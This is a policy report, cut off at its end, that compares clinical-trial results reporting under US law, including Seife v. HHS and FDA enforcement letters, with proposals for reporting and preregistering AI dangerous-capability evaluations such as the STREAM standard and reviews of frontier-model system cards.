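| | Methods | Prompts, tools and sampling | Full detail, including time and token limits |
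| Performance | Score | A suitable statistic, such as the mean or maximum | Reason for the choice |
| | Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar | Number of runs |
| | Other conditions | Results, or a statement that there are none | Clear figures, or the reason for having none |
| Baseline | Human sample | Number and qualifications | Recruitment |
| | Human scores | A summary statistic | Uncertainty; differences from the model's test |
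| | Human conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives; time actually spent |
| | No human baseline | The reason | Supporting details |
| | Alternative baseline | Another way to interpret the score | Why it is valid; main uncertainties |
| Interpretation | Conclusion | The risk conclusion and its effect on decisions | Weight of each test; other evidence |
| | Falsification | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance |
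| | Forecast | Likely improvement over the next 3 to 6 months | Reasons; when the next threshold may arrive |
| | Time | Some indication of how long staff had to weigh the results before release | A rough figure |
| | Disagreements | Whether there were any | What they were; how the developer handled them |

Some criteria are alternatives. Those on human graders, for example, do not apply to a multiple-choice test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies the standard. Information published elsewhere does not count, because a reader should find the evidence in one place. A developer may withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them in the card.

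The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a useless test well. The Final Rule on trial results has the same limitation.

STREAM differs from a trial record in its last five criteria, which call for the kind of interpretation that NIH excluded. The falsification criterion is the best defence against spin. A similar criterion for Anthropic's political-influence test would have required the company to state whether it had decided on its objections before seeing the score.

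### Three system cards from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write the standard. Two of them scored most of the tests independently, though only one scored Gemini's at first. The group then discussed disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The developers published the cards between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so a low score does not mean a company ignored it.

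| Item | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met for a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
| Human expert scores on a shared virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals on that test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
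| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

At least one card fully met eight of the 23 criteria in the researchers' overall tally. Another eight were only partly met by any card, and the remaining seven were not met at all. The virology rows suggest that some improvements would take little effort. Google could have included the human scores that its rivals reported, and its rivals could have reported confidence intervals as Google did.

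Gemini's results looked very different without human scores. Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether the improvement was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

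A test's format can affect whether a new model appears to have improved. In OpenAI's card, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, which suggests no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the card. OpenAI clearly explained its changes to another test.

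Anthropic's card included no example question from its private 33-question test on biological weapons, so a reader could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an experiment. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how a set of results would have combined to raise the overall risk level.

Reed's team chose these cards because they were among the most detailed of their time, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The team's overall impression was that reporting had improved over the years.

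### What system cards disclose in 2026

System cards have become longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog review by Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the card for those models at 319 pages. The main biological conclusions are still judgements in prose. Anthropic says in the card that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This candid disclosure meets part of STREAM's criteria for reporting uncertainty.

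Anthropic's conclusion about a later model, Claude Opus 5, rests partly on its judgment that the model's biological and chemical risk does not exceed that of Mythos 5. To learn how high that risk is, a reader must consult the earlier Mythos 5 card, whose finding is uncertain. McCaslin and colleagues warned that comparisons between models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of danger rises. Anthropic describes the smaller Sonnet 5 as giving "limited" help to people who could not otherwise build biological or chemical weapons, and says it is unsure how much the model might speed up people with expertise.

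OpenAI (2026) includes a dated list of changes in its card for GPT-6 Astra, similar to the public history of a trial record. On 22 September it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* also connects a finding to a decision, as STREAM recommends. It states that the model reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, explains what the level means, and lists the protections that followed.

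The bigger change is that Anthropic now tests mainly whether its models can replace or speed up experts, because it already treats several of them as able to help novices with known weapons. According to the *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, Anthropic used both automated and human-run evaluations to test this before it released Mythos 5.1, and the newest automated one dates from a card published in May 2026. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, so a developer could fully meet the standard while saying very little about its human-run tests.

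Falsification conditions may also be getting harder to obtain. According to an unofficial summary by hugobowne (*Section 2*), Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment.

### Preregistering AI experiments

STREAM mostly applies after a test, when the developer writes it up. Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before collecting any data, as trial sponsors do. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for it in behavioural experiments that use AI models in place of human participants. The paper lists the choices that researchers can make after seeing results. Nearly all of them also arise in dangerous-capability evaluations, where developers are usually tempted to aim for a low score. The examples in the last column are invented.

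| Stage | Choices open after seeing results | Use by a developer that wants a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, randomness settings, computing budget, fine-tuning | Report an earlier, weaker version |
| Surroundings | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number and roles of agents, timing of requests | Leave out web search |
| Prompt | Wording, examples, length of context, documents supplied, order of instructions | Ask for short answers |
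| Design | Tasks, individual questions, number of samples | Drop a topic on which the model did well |
| Responses | Rules for reading answers, handling of refusals, validity criteria, retries | Count refusals as wrong answers |
| Analysis | Outcome, method of averaging, statistical test, adjustments, choice among metrics, exclusions | Give the mean and omit the maximum |
| Reporting | Which models and conditions to include, what to call planned, which pilot studies to mention | Omit the most capable setup |

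Vaccaro shows how much such choices can matter with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, making 2,430 versions of the experiment (9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2). On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. By honestly reporting different subsets of these results, researchers could conclude either that AI models anchor like people or that they do not anchor at all.

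One proposed template requires the exact model version, settings and prompts, the main outcome, and the rules for handling refusals and exclusions. Researchers must list every model and prompt they plan to compare, and report them all. They must also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration should be required when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because at that price nothing else stops a researcher from trying versions until one works. The argument is a reply to some economists who consider preregistration pointless for such experiments. Publishing the code is no substitute, because it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't show them the abandoned ones.

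Vaccaro's reply to cheating is weaker. A researcher can explore in private and then register the version that worked, and she relies on the required pilot history to make lying about this riskier. A clinical trial leaves evidence with hospitals, patients and an ethics committee, but a company's AI test may leave none outside the company's own logs, so outsiders would struggle to catch a false history.

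A more general procedure comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. The ten authors include two staff members of the European Commission's AI Office, writing in a personal capacity. They divide an evaluation into six phases:

1. Set the goals and the criteria for success.
2. Choose the tests and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and register it.
4. Run pilot tests, collect the data and clean them.
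5. Carry out the planned analysis and check unusual results.
6. Draw conclusions, explain any departures from the plan, and add the final report to the registration.

The registration can be public, or private with access for selected reviewers. Carro and colleagues recommend seeking feedback on the plan, partly because a reviewer who can request changes makes it harder to present a finished study as a planned one. They also suggest deciding in advance which tests will be used to develop a model and which will be used to evaluate the finished model. This would suit AI companies, which test a model many times during training and could otherwise choose which results to report.

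Carro and colleagues answer two common objections to planning. The first is that planning takes work, but it comes before the expensive part of the project, when mistakes are still easy to fix. The second is that a plan forbids exploration, but evaluators may depart from it if they say so. The team concedes that its method is poorly suited to routine tests, pure exploration and very short timelines.

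### Proposals for an AI registry

Preregistered plans need a registry. *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* (Hill, 2026) proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", a central system in which organisations would register new AI products and major updates and assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects before release. The assessments could be small pilots, simulations or longer studies. High-risk systems would have to meet predefined safety and trust thresholds before deployment.

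The one-page proposal borrows only a central register and early registration from ClinicalTrials.gov, less than its name suggests. It does not specify data elements, a deadline for results or a way to check them, which have mattered most in trial reporting. It also adds an approval power, which for drugs belongs to the FDA rather than ClinicalTrials.gov, so Hill is proposing both a registry and a regulator.

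*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases of frontier models. Developers would report facts such as a model's size, architecture, training data and computing power before public deployment. Governments would then know which models exist, but exposing a missing test would require an entry for each planned evaluation, just as ClinicalTrials.gov has an entry for each trial rather than each drug.

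### A biology test in the fields of a trial record

Suppose a developer tests "Model X" five times on the same 200 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The developer could fill in a form based on the US results record, as in this example with invented numbers.

| Field in a trial record | Entry for the AI test | Does the field transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Model X, version of 3 March, without safeguards; released version dated 20 March | With a new definition |
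| Dose and schedule | Web search allowed; ten minutes per question; prompt attached | With a new definition |
| Primary outcome | Average share of questions answered correctly over five runs; registered on 1 March | Directly |
| Participant flow | 1,000 attempts started; 940 answers; 40 refusals; 20 software crashes | With a new definition |
| Baseline characteristics | 50 easy, 100 medium and 50 hard questions | With a new definition |
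| Number analysed | 1,000 attempts at 200 questions; a missing answer counts as wrong | With a new definition |
| Result and uncertainty | 57.4% (95% confidence interval 51.9% to 62.9%) | Directly |
| Comparison arm | 20 virologists without AI: 52% (45% to 59%) | With a new definition |
| Adverse events and deaths | – | No equivalent |
| Protocol and analysis plan | Attached; one example question, the rest withheld | Directly, with more redaction |
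| No such field | A score of 60% or more leads to further testing | New field |
| No such field | 200 hours spent improving prompts and tools | New field |

The treatment field needs a new definition because a developer may keep training a model after the test. In this case, the released version is 17 days newer than the tested one, so the entry should include an estimate of how much more capable it is.

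The row for failed attempts could decide whether the model is tested further. The model gave 574 correct answers, or 57.4% of all attempts, which is below the 60% threshold. If the developer left out the refusals and crashes, the score would be 61.1% (574 ÷ 940), which is above it. Either rule is defensible, though it would be better to repeat the crashed attempts. Readers can calculate both scores from the counts, and the registered plan shows which rule the developer chose before it knew the score.

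The number analysed is hard to define when a model attempts each question several times. Five attempts at one question are not five independent pieces of evidence, since a model that can answer the question will probably get it right each time. The interval in the table therefore uses the 200 questions as the sample, and assumes that their average scores have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Treating all 1,000 attempts as independent would shrink the margin from 5.5 points to 3.1 and make the result look more certain than it is. ClinicalTrials.gov deals with a similar problem by letting trials count hips instead of patients.

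The virologists are not a true comparison arm, because the human and model groups were not created by random assignment. An uplift study has randomised arms, so nearly every trial reporting field applies to it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining who counts as screened, enrolled, completed and analysed, and naming possible harms in advance, such as over-reliance on AI or loss of skill. An uplift study would therefore need an adverse-events table. A benchmark does not, because it has no participants to harm and reports the dangerous capability as its primary outcome.

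Reports of AI dangerous-capability tests need to state how hard the testers tried to get a strong result, something clinical trial records have no field for. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, the same model's average score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five answers. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety if the testers spent only an afternoon working on prompts.

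### Immature methods and box-ticking

Critics can fairly object that a fixed form would lock in the current methods of a young science. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating frontier AI as not fully mature, and current tests as generally unable to rule out a harmful capability. The funder Open Philanthropy has also called the science underdeveloped. The objection has some force because Anthropic uses human-run tests, which STREAM does not cover. If a legislature had made STREAM compulsory in 2025, developers might now be completing long forms about only part of their evidence.

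McCaslin and colleagues labelled their standard "version 1" and expect to revise it. The trial registry has also changed over time, gaining a table of deaths and an "other" option for statistical methods. Their standard specifies what developers should report about a test but leaves the test's design to them. Fields for the model version, the planned outcome and the number of failed attempts would probably outlast any particular benchmark, so a law could require a short core of such fields and leave the finer details to a voluntary standard. New formats are still appearing, including *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which is another reason to keep the compulsory part short. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes making developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, a complementary requirement that depends less on the method used.

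Box-ticking is harder to prevent. McCaslin's team replaced vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, because a developer cannot answer those with a general assurance. But several criteria give full marks for explaining why something was not done. A developer that never checked its automated grader, tried no alternative conditions and recruited no human experts could get every point on those items by justifying each omission. This is still better than silence, because readers learn that the checks are missing. But someone has to read even high-scoring reports sceptically, since sponsors have uploaded inadequate documents to CTIS when nobody scrutinised them.

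The burden on developers depends on timing. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and they supply a three-page template. Preregistration takes more effort and is hard to fit into a rushed schedule, and AI companies often test models in the last days before a release. Developers in the greatest hurry are therefore the least likely to register a plan, although their answers to STREAM's question about time would at least show how little their staff had.

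## Which trials must report: Seife v. HHS and the limits of coverage

Even a well-designed reporting form provides no information about trials the law does not cover. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and Califf and colleagues note that the US reporting law does not cover most of them. Until 2020, the government also interpreted the law as exempting many of the trials on which the FDA had based drug approvals. That interpretation changed only after a journalist and a former FDA official sued.

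### The test for an applicable clinical trial

For drug trials that began on or after 18 January 2017, NIH's test comes down to four questions, and the law covers a trial only if all four answers are yes. In the table, the blood-pressure trial takes place in Ohio. The back-pain company already sells its pill in the United States for another condition, but it makes the pill in Ireland and runs the trial in Brazil and India.

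| Question | Blood-pressure drug | Back-pain pill |
|---|---|---|
| Do the researchers assign treatments, rather than just observe patients? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the trial in a phase other than phase 1? | Yes (phase 3) | Yes (phase 2) |
| Does it study a drug that the FDA regulates? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have a US site, a drug exported from the US for the trial, or an application to the FDA to test the drug? | Yes (a US site) | No |
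| Must the sponsor report results? | Yes | No |

The back-pain company doesn't have to report anything to the US registry, although Americans may already be taking its pill. If it added one hospital in Texas halfway through the trial, the law would cover the trial, because a trial only has to meet the conditions at some point.

The 2007 law refers to "controlled" trials. NIH counts any trial with a planned outcome as controlled, even one with a single arm, since researchers can compare patients' later condition with their condition at the start.

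The test for devices is similar, but it excludes feasibility studies instead of phase 1 trials. The rules also exclude observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and studies of tobacco products. By the FDA's typical figures, about 30% of drugs go no further than phase 1, and because phase 1 trials are excluded, the public may never see any results for those drugs.

The sponsor supplies the answers to all four questions when it registers the trial. Software can apply the test to those answers but cannot verify them. A researcher who tests an old generic drug for a new purpose might honestly believe that the FDA does not regulate the study. Even the FDA seems to infer which trials the law covers. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), the agency's internal review looked at trials "highly likely" to be subject to the law. California's AI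 law has a similar weakness because it applies above a set amount of computing power, and the developer is best placed to measure how much it used.

### Certificates of delay

A sponsor can postpone its results by filing a certificate before the normal one-year deadline.

| | Product not yet approved for any use | New use of an approved product |
|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor certifies | It is still developing the product and is seeking approval, or may do so later | The sponsor makes the product and has applied for approval of the new use, or will within a year |
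| Events that end the delay | Approval, or withdrawal of the application for at least 210 days | The same events, or an FDA letter that ends the review without approval |
| New deadline | 30 days after the earliest such event | 30 days after the earliest such event |
| Latest possible date | Two years after the certificate | Two years after the certificate |

Suppose researchers take the final measurement in the blood-pressure trial on 1 June 2027, so the results are due a year later. Just before that deadline, the company files a certificate for its new drug. If the FDA approves the drug on 1 September 2028, the results are due on 1 October. If the FDA has not decided by late May 2030, the company must report anyway, almost three years after the final measurement.

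Almost any company with a drug in development can truthfully say that it "may" seek approval one day, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. The two-year limit stops this from becoming a permanent exemption. Sponsors can also ask NIH for an extension for good cause, more than once. They must give reasons and an expected date, and NIH can refuse.

### The gap before the Final Rule

The 2007 law required "basic results", mainly the baseline and outcome data, for trials of approved products. Congress told NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), to issue regulations by September 2010 that would require more information and decide whether trials of unapproved products also had to report. HHS issued the Final Rule six years late and extended reporting to trials of unapproved products, but only those that reached their final primary measurement on or after 18 January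 2017.

HHS still had to decide how to treat an older trial of a product that the FDA approved after the trial ended. In the preamble, the explanatory text published with the rule, HHS said that only the product's approval status on the date of the final primary measurement would count.

HHS's reading permanently exempted the trials behind a new drug's approval, because a company usually has to complete them before the FDA will approve the drug. The company would have had to report results from a later study of the same drug if the study began after approval.

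In the *Complaint* that opened the lawsuit, Seife and Lurie (2018) named several important trials with no results in the registry, including two of the antibiotic oritavancin and one of TAS-102, a drug for advanced bowel cancer. Results missing from the registry may still appear in a journal, but articles often leave out harms that a registry record would include.

### Who sued, and over which drugs

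Charles Seife is a journalism professor at New York University who investigates drug trials and the FDA. Peter Lurie, a doctor and former FDA associate commissioner, heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a health watchdog. They sued HHS, NIH and the FDA in federal court in New York in December 2018. CSPI's *Transparency advocates win victory for public access to clinical trial data* credits law clinics at Yale and New York University with bringing the case, and a Yale student, Simon Brewer, argued it.

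The plaintiffs first had to show that the missing results harmed them in a way Congress had meant to prevent. One of the two examples Seife gave from his research was a trial of eteplirsen, a drug that treats a rare muscle disease and costs $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The FDA's review team had recommended against approval because it considered the trials flawed, but a senior official overruled the team. The trial's results appeared in the registry in July 2019, a month after Seife told the court he needed them.

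The other example was a trial of omadacycline, an antibiotic. Its maker, Paratek, first listed 790 patients, then listed 143 when it ended the trial early in 2012. The FDA approved the drug in 2018, and the trial's results were still not public.

In *Memorandum and Order* (February 2020), Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald accepted that the lack of omadacycline results harmed Seife's research into the drug's safety. She dismissed Lurie from this part of the case because he wanted the missing results for comparing registries, which was not the purpose of the law. The challenge to a ten-year exemption therefore depended on the research of Seife, a journalist.

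### Why the court rejected the government's reading

The law requires basic results for each applicable trial of a drug that "is approved". HHS took this to mean approved when the trial ended, but Judge Buchwald took it to mean approved now. She cited the Oxford English Dictionary to show that "is" is in the present tense. The government's lawyers had already conceded this at the hearing.

Another clause, which covers trials completed before a drug's first approval, supported her reading. It says that the responsible party "shall submit" basic results within 30 days of that approval. The government argued that the clause only set a deadline in case HHS chose to require those results. Buchwald replied that "shall submit" creates a duty, and that Congress had left HHS a choice only about the additional information, such as protocols, for products that remain unapproved.

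The government also reasoned that because a trial of an unapproved drug is one "completed before" approval, any trial completed before approval must be a trial of an unapproved drug. Buchwald called this illogical. If researchers finished testing a drug in 2012 and the FDA approved it in 2015, the trial was completed before approval, but the drug is approved today.

The government's most sympathetic argument was that the court should not retroactively impose a duty on nearly a decade of past trials. Buchwald answered that sponsors had known of the duty since 2007, and that HHS had created the problem itself by saying the opposite in 2016. That answer is legally sound but a little hard on sponsors. *Federal District Court Holds Clinical Trial Sponsors Must Submit More Data* (2020), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the treatment of these trials one of the most confusing issues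 in results reporting.

Courts at the time often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but Buchwald found this one clear. She set aside HHS's interpretation but left the rule's text in place, because the text repeats the words of the law and so has the same meaning. The table shows how the ruling changed the duty to report basic results for applicable trials.

| Final primary measurement | Product's status then | Approved later? | HHS's reading | After the ruling |
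|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 18 January 2017 | Approved | – | Must report | Must report |
| Before 18 January 2017 | Unapproved | Yes | Exempt | Must report within 30 days of approval |
| Before 18 January 2017 | Unapproved | No | Exempt | Exempt unless the FDA approves it |
| On or after 18 January 2017 | Either | Either | Must report | Must report |

The ruling did not help readers who want to know why an older drug never reached the market, because those trials remain exempt.

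### The claim that failed

Seife and Lurie also wanted NIH to mark overdue trials publicly, as the law seems to require. If HHS "determines" that information is missing or false, it must notify the responsible party, which then has 30 days to correct the problem before it risks fines. HHS gave this task to the FDA. Under a separate clause, if a responsible party "fails to submit" information, NIH must post a notice in the trial's registry entry and make such notices easy to search. By February 2020, the FDA had never issued a Notice of Noncompliance, and NIH had neither posted a notice nor built a search tool.

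The plaintiffs argued that NIH's duty was automatic, because the clause about NIH does not mention a determination. Buchwald rejected this in three steps:

1. The FDA must send a notice only once it has determined that information is missing or false. Under an earlier appeals court ruling on similar wording in the Clean Air Act, an agency is free to decide whether to make such a determination, and courts generally cannot review a decision not to enforce.
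2. NIH's notice must state any penalties and whether the responsible party has corrected the record. Neither fact exists until the FDA has sent its own notice.
3. NIH therefore has no duty to post anything until the FDA acts, and no duty to build a search tool for notices that do not exist.

The second step is open to question. The law requires NIH to list the penalties imposed, "if any", so NIH could presumably have written "none" and "not corrected". But under the plaintiffs' reading, both agencies would have had to check every trial independently, and Buchwald saw no sign that Congress wanted that.

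The plaintiffs also suggested that years of inaction amounted to abandoning the law. The Supreme Court has left open a possible exception for an agency that expressly adopts an extreme policy of not enforcing a law. The FDA had issued no notices, but it had not expressly adopted such a policy. Inaction is thus harder to challenge when an agency never announces it as a policy.

Lawmakers could avoid this problem by making the public notice depend on a fact that software can detect, such as a missed deadline with no results on file. In the United States, the notice still depends on the FDA, which issued its first Notice of Noncompliance in April 2021 (Cato and Butler, 2021, *FDA Cracks Down on ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Failures*).

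### What happened after the ruling

Estimates of how many trials the ruling affected vary widely, and there appears to be no official count. CSPI expected data from "potentially hundreds" of trials, while Sami (2020), in *Court Ruling Requires Sponsors to Submit 10 Years of Retroactive Clinical Trial Data*, gave a figure of up to 12,000. The larger figure may come from a misunderstanding of Seife and Lurie's complaint, which quotes a count of 11,714 unreported trials by major sponsors. That count was not limited to trials in the gap.

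Wicks and Clissold's *Court Determines that Decade's Worth of Missing Data Must Be Published* (2020) noted soon after the ruling that it left unclear whether the FDA would make sponsors report and how long they would have. The government did not appeal. On 28 July 2020, NIH accepted the court's reading in its *Policy Update* (2020) and warned that it might take action against grant recipients who reported late. For many of the affected trials, the deadline of 30 days after approval had passed years earlier. Ropes & Gray's *NIH Updates ClinicalTrials Guidance to Address Seife v. HHS* (2020) reports that NIH told the sponsors of those trials to submit results "as soon as possible" and set no date.

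Some institutions relayed the message to their researchers. In August 2020, for example, *ClinicalTrials.gov Tip of the Week* (2020), from the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus, told researchers there to review their registry records, even for older studies. *The Lost Decade* (2021), a commentary in a managed-care journal, predicted that the ruling would have little practical effect without enforcement and that its main legacy might be voluntary reporting.

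NIH did not tell sponsors plainly that these trials had to report until almost 13 years after the law passed. Much of the trouble came from making the duty depend on approval, which may come long after a trial ends. Suppose a university tested a drug in 2012, and a company wins approval for it in 2027. The university would then have 30 days to report a 15-year-old trial, possibly after the researchers had left and without anyone there knowing about the approval. The FDA would know, and since 2009 it has had a form for companies applying for approval to certify that they have met the registry's requirements. For trials that ended in 2017 or later, approval can change the deadline but not the duty to report, so this kind of gap should not recur. But coverage still depends on what sponsors enter about their own trials.

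## How the FDA has enforced results reporting

The ruling in *Seife v. HHS* left the FDA free to decide when to pursue a sponsor that has not reported results, and the agency has relied almost entirely on letters. By April 2026 it had sent 232 Pre-Notices and eight Notices of Noncompliance, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott. It sent two more Notices in October, and it has apparently never fined anyone.

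### From reminder to fine

| Step | What the FDA does | What the sponsor faces |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Sends an automated email about trials that seem overdue | A request to comply voluntarily |
| Pre-Notice | Sends a letter about one trial, after staff have checked it | 30 days before the FDA looks at the trial again |
| Notice of Noncompliance | Publishes a formal finding, which NIH adds to the trial's registry entry | 30 days to correct the record |
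| Civil penalty | Files an administrative complaint | Up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day after the 30 days |
| Court action | Seeks an injunction or a criminal prosecution | A court order or a conviction |

These are the amounts in the law itself. The government raises them each year for inflation, as the FDA explained in a March 2026 Pre-Notice to Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company. Sponsors with federal grants can also lose funding.

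If the company in the blood-pressure trial received a Notice and reported a year later, the daily penalty would run for 335 days. The company could owe $3.35 million, plus $10,000 for the original violation. That would hurt a small company but hardly affect a large one.

A company that reports within 30 days of the Notice avoids the daily penalty. The FDA also says on its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, which lists its Notices, that it will take any correction into account when it considers a fine. A company could therefore miss the legal deadline by years, ignore the Pre-Notice, report soon after the Notice and probably pay nothing.

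Failing to report results might also hurt a company in court. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* warns that patients who sue a company could cite missing results as evidence of concealment, even if the FDA imposes no penalty. McDermott's lawyers add that a company may face securities fraud claims if it praised a drug to investors while withholding a bad result. Law firms have an interest in alarming their clients, but both risks are plausible.

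### The ten Notices

The FDA had the power to issue Notices for more than 13 years before it issued one. The table combines the FDA's list as of July 2026 with the two Notices from October reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). The last column gives the date of the response letter that the FDA lists for each case, which seems to mark when the case closed.

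| Recipient | Notice | Response letter |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | 27 April 2021 | 13 December 2021 |
| Accuitis | 26 July 2021 | 26 May 2022 |
| An individual doctor | 31 August 2021 | 20 December 2021 |
| Ocugen | 15 April 2022 | 1 August 2022 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | 19 July 2023 | 22 November 2023 |
| FADOI Foundation | 19 December 2024 | 30 September 2025 |
| Mezzion Pharma | 28 January 2026 | None by July |
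| An individual doctor | Early 2026 | None by July |
| Duchesnay | October 2026 | – |
| Addex | October 2026 | – |

The penalties column in the FDA's list was empty in July. Lawyers have expected tougher enforcement for some time. Morgan Lewis' *Clinicaltrials.gov* (2025) called the FADOI Notice a possible sign of this, but the next Notice came 13 months later.

None of the recipients is a large drug company or a university, although they run many of the trials that the law covers. This is probably because the FDA sends Notices to sponsors that don't respond adequately to a Pre-Notice, and large institutions usually have staff who answer letters from regulators. The list is therefore a better guide to which sponsors ignore the FDA than to which missing results matter most.

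Some recipients had already made their results public. The doctor who received a Notice in August 2021 had answered the Pre-Notice by sending the FDA a published article about the trial. *FDA Issues First Notices of Noncompliance on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (Chapman, 2022) reports that FDA staff explained in several conversations that an article does not satisfy the law. The distinction matters because articles often omit harms.

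Duchesnay had tested a drug for nausea in pregnant teenagers. The company had entered results into the registry's submission system by June 2022 but never finished submitting them, so the data were still not public when the FDA sent its Pre-Notice almost four years later.

### The Acceleron case

The first Notice concerned a trial by Acceleron, an American biotechnology company. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) gives the dates of the trial and the Pre-Notice.

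1. June 2017: the trial ends. Results would normally be due a year later.
2. July 2020: the FDA sends a Pre-Notice. Acceleron does not reply.
3. 27 April 2021: the FDA issues the Notice and threatens fines.
4. Within a day: Acceleron submits the results, according to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*.
5. 25 May 2021: the trade press reports that the study was negative.
6. 13 December 2021: the date of the response letter on the FDA's list.

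NIH estimates that each results record takes 40 hours, so Acceleron had probably done much of the work before the Notice arrived. Most of the delay came from the FDA, which waited about two years after the normal deadline to send its first letter and another nine months to send the second.

### How often a letter was enough

Most sponsors report results after the first letter. Reshma Ramachandran of the Yale School of Medicine and her colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the 58 Pre-Notices the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021. Craven reports that 57 concerned missing results and that the median time to submission was 22 days. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 90% of sponsors complied.

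Later figures fit this pattern, since the FDA followed up only eight of its first 232 Pre-Notices with a Notice. The other 224 did not necessarily all lead to reported results, because the FDA has closed some cases where the company no longer existed, and recent cases may still be open.

There was no comparison group, so some of these sponsors might have reported anyway. But many of the trials were long overdue, so the median of 22 days is unlikely to be a coincidence.

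Curtin and colleagues also found, in 32 cases, that sponsors responded sooner when the FDA wrote to them sooner. They infer that sending letters earlier would lead sponsors to report results earlier. This is plausible, but part of the pattern could arise because trials that have been overdue for longer are more likely to have lost the staff who understood their data.

The main limitation of Pre-Notices is that the FDA sends so few. Ramachandran told Craven that the FDA sent a wave of them in 2013 and 2014, then almost stopped until 2020. From April 2021 to April 2026 it sent about 174, or 35 a year. At that rate, it would need more than 80 years to send one for each of roughly 3,000 trials.

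### The March 2026 reminders

On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In its announcement two weeks later, it said that 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results in the registry.

The agency later told the magazine Undark that this was its first broad, targeted email campaign, and that automated messages let it reach more sponsors with existing resources. TranspariMED, a campaign group, quotes the statement in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* and notes that it had earlier suggested the same approach. It adds that the FDA had never before contacted most of the institutions about their duty to report.

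The 29.6% is a rough estimate. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined or how many of the trials tested drugs versus devices. The FDA told Undark that it had searched for trials that still had no results more than a year after their final primary measurement. If the search included trials whose sponsors had a valid certificate of delay, some of the trials were not yet overdue. An independent tracker's figure for the missing share is 21.5%.

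Nobody seems to have published how many of the 3,000 trials have reported since. Till Bruckner of TranspariMED expected the emails to produce hundreds of results, and the group plans to request the list of recipients and check. Even 300 new results would be more than all the Pre-Notices since 2013 could have produced, but they would cover only a tenth of the trials. The FDA could find out by rechecking the trials in the registry. The answer would be useful because an automated email takes almost no staff time, while a Pre-Notice takes hours.

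### Forgetfulness or concealment

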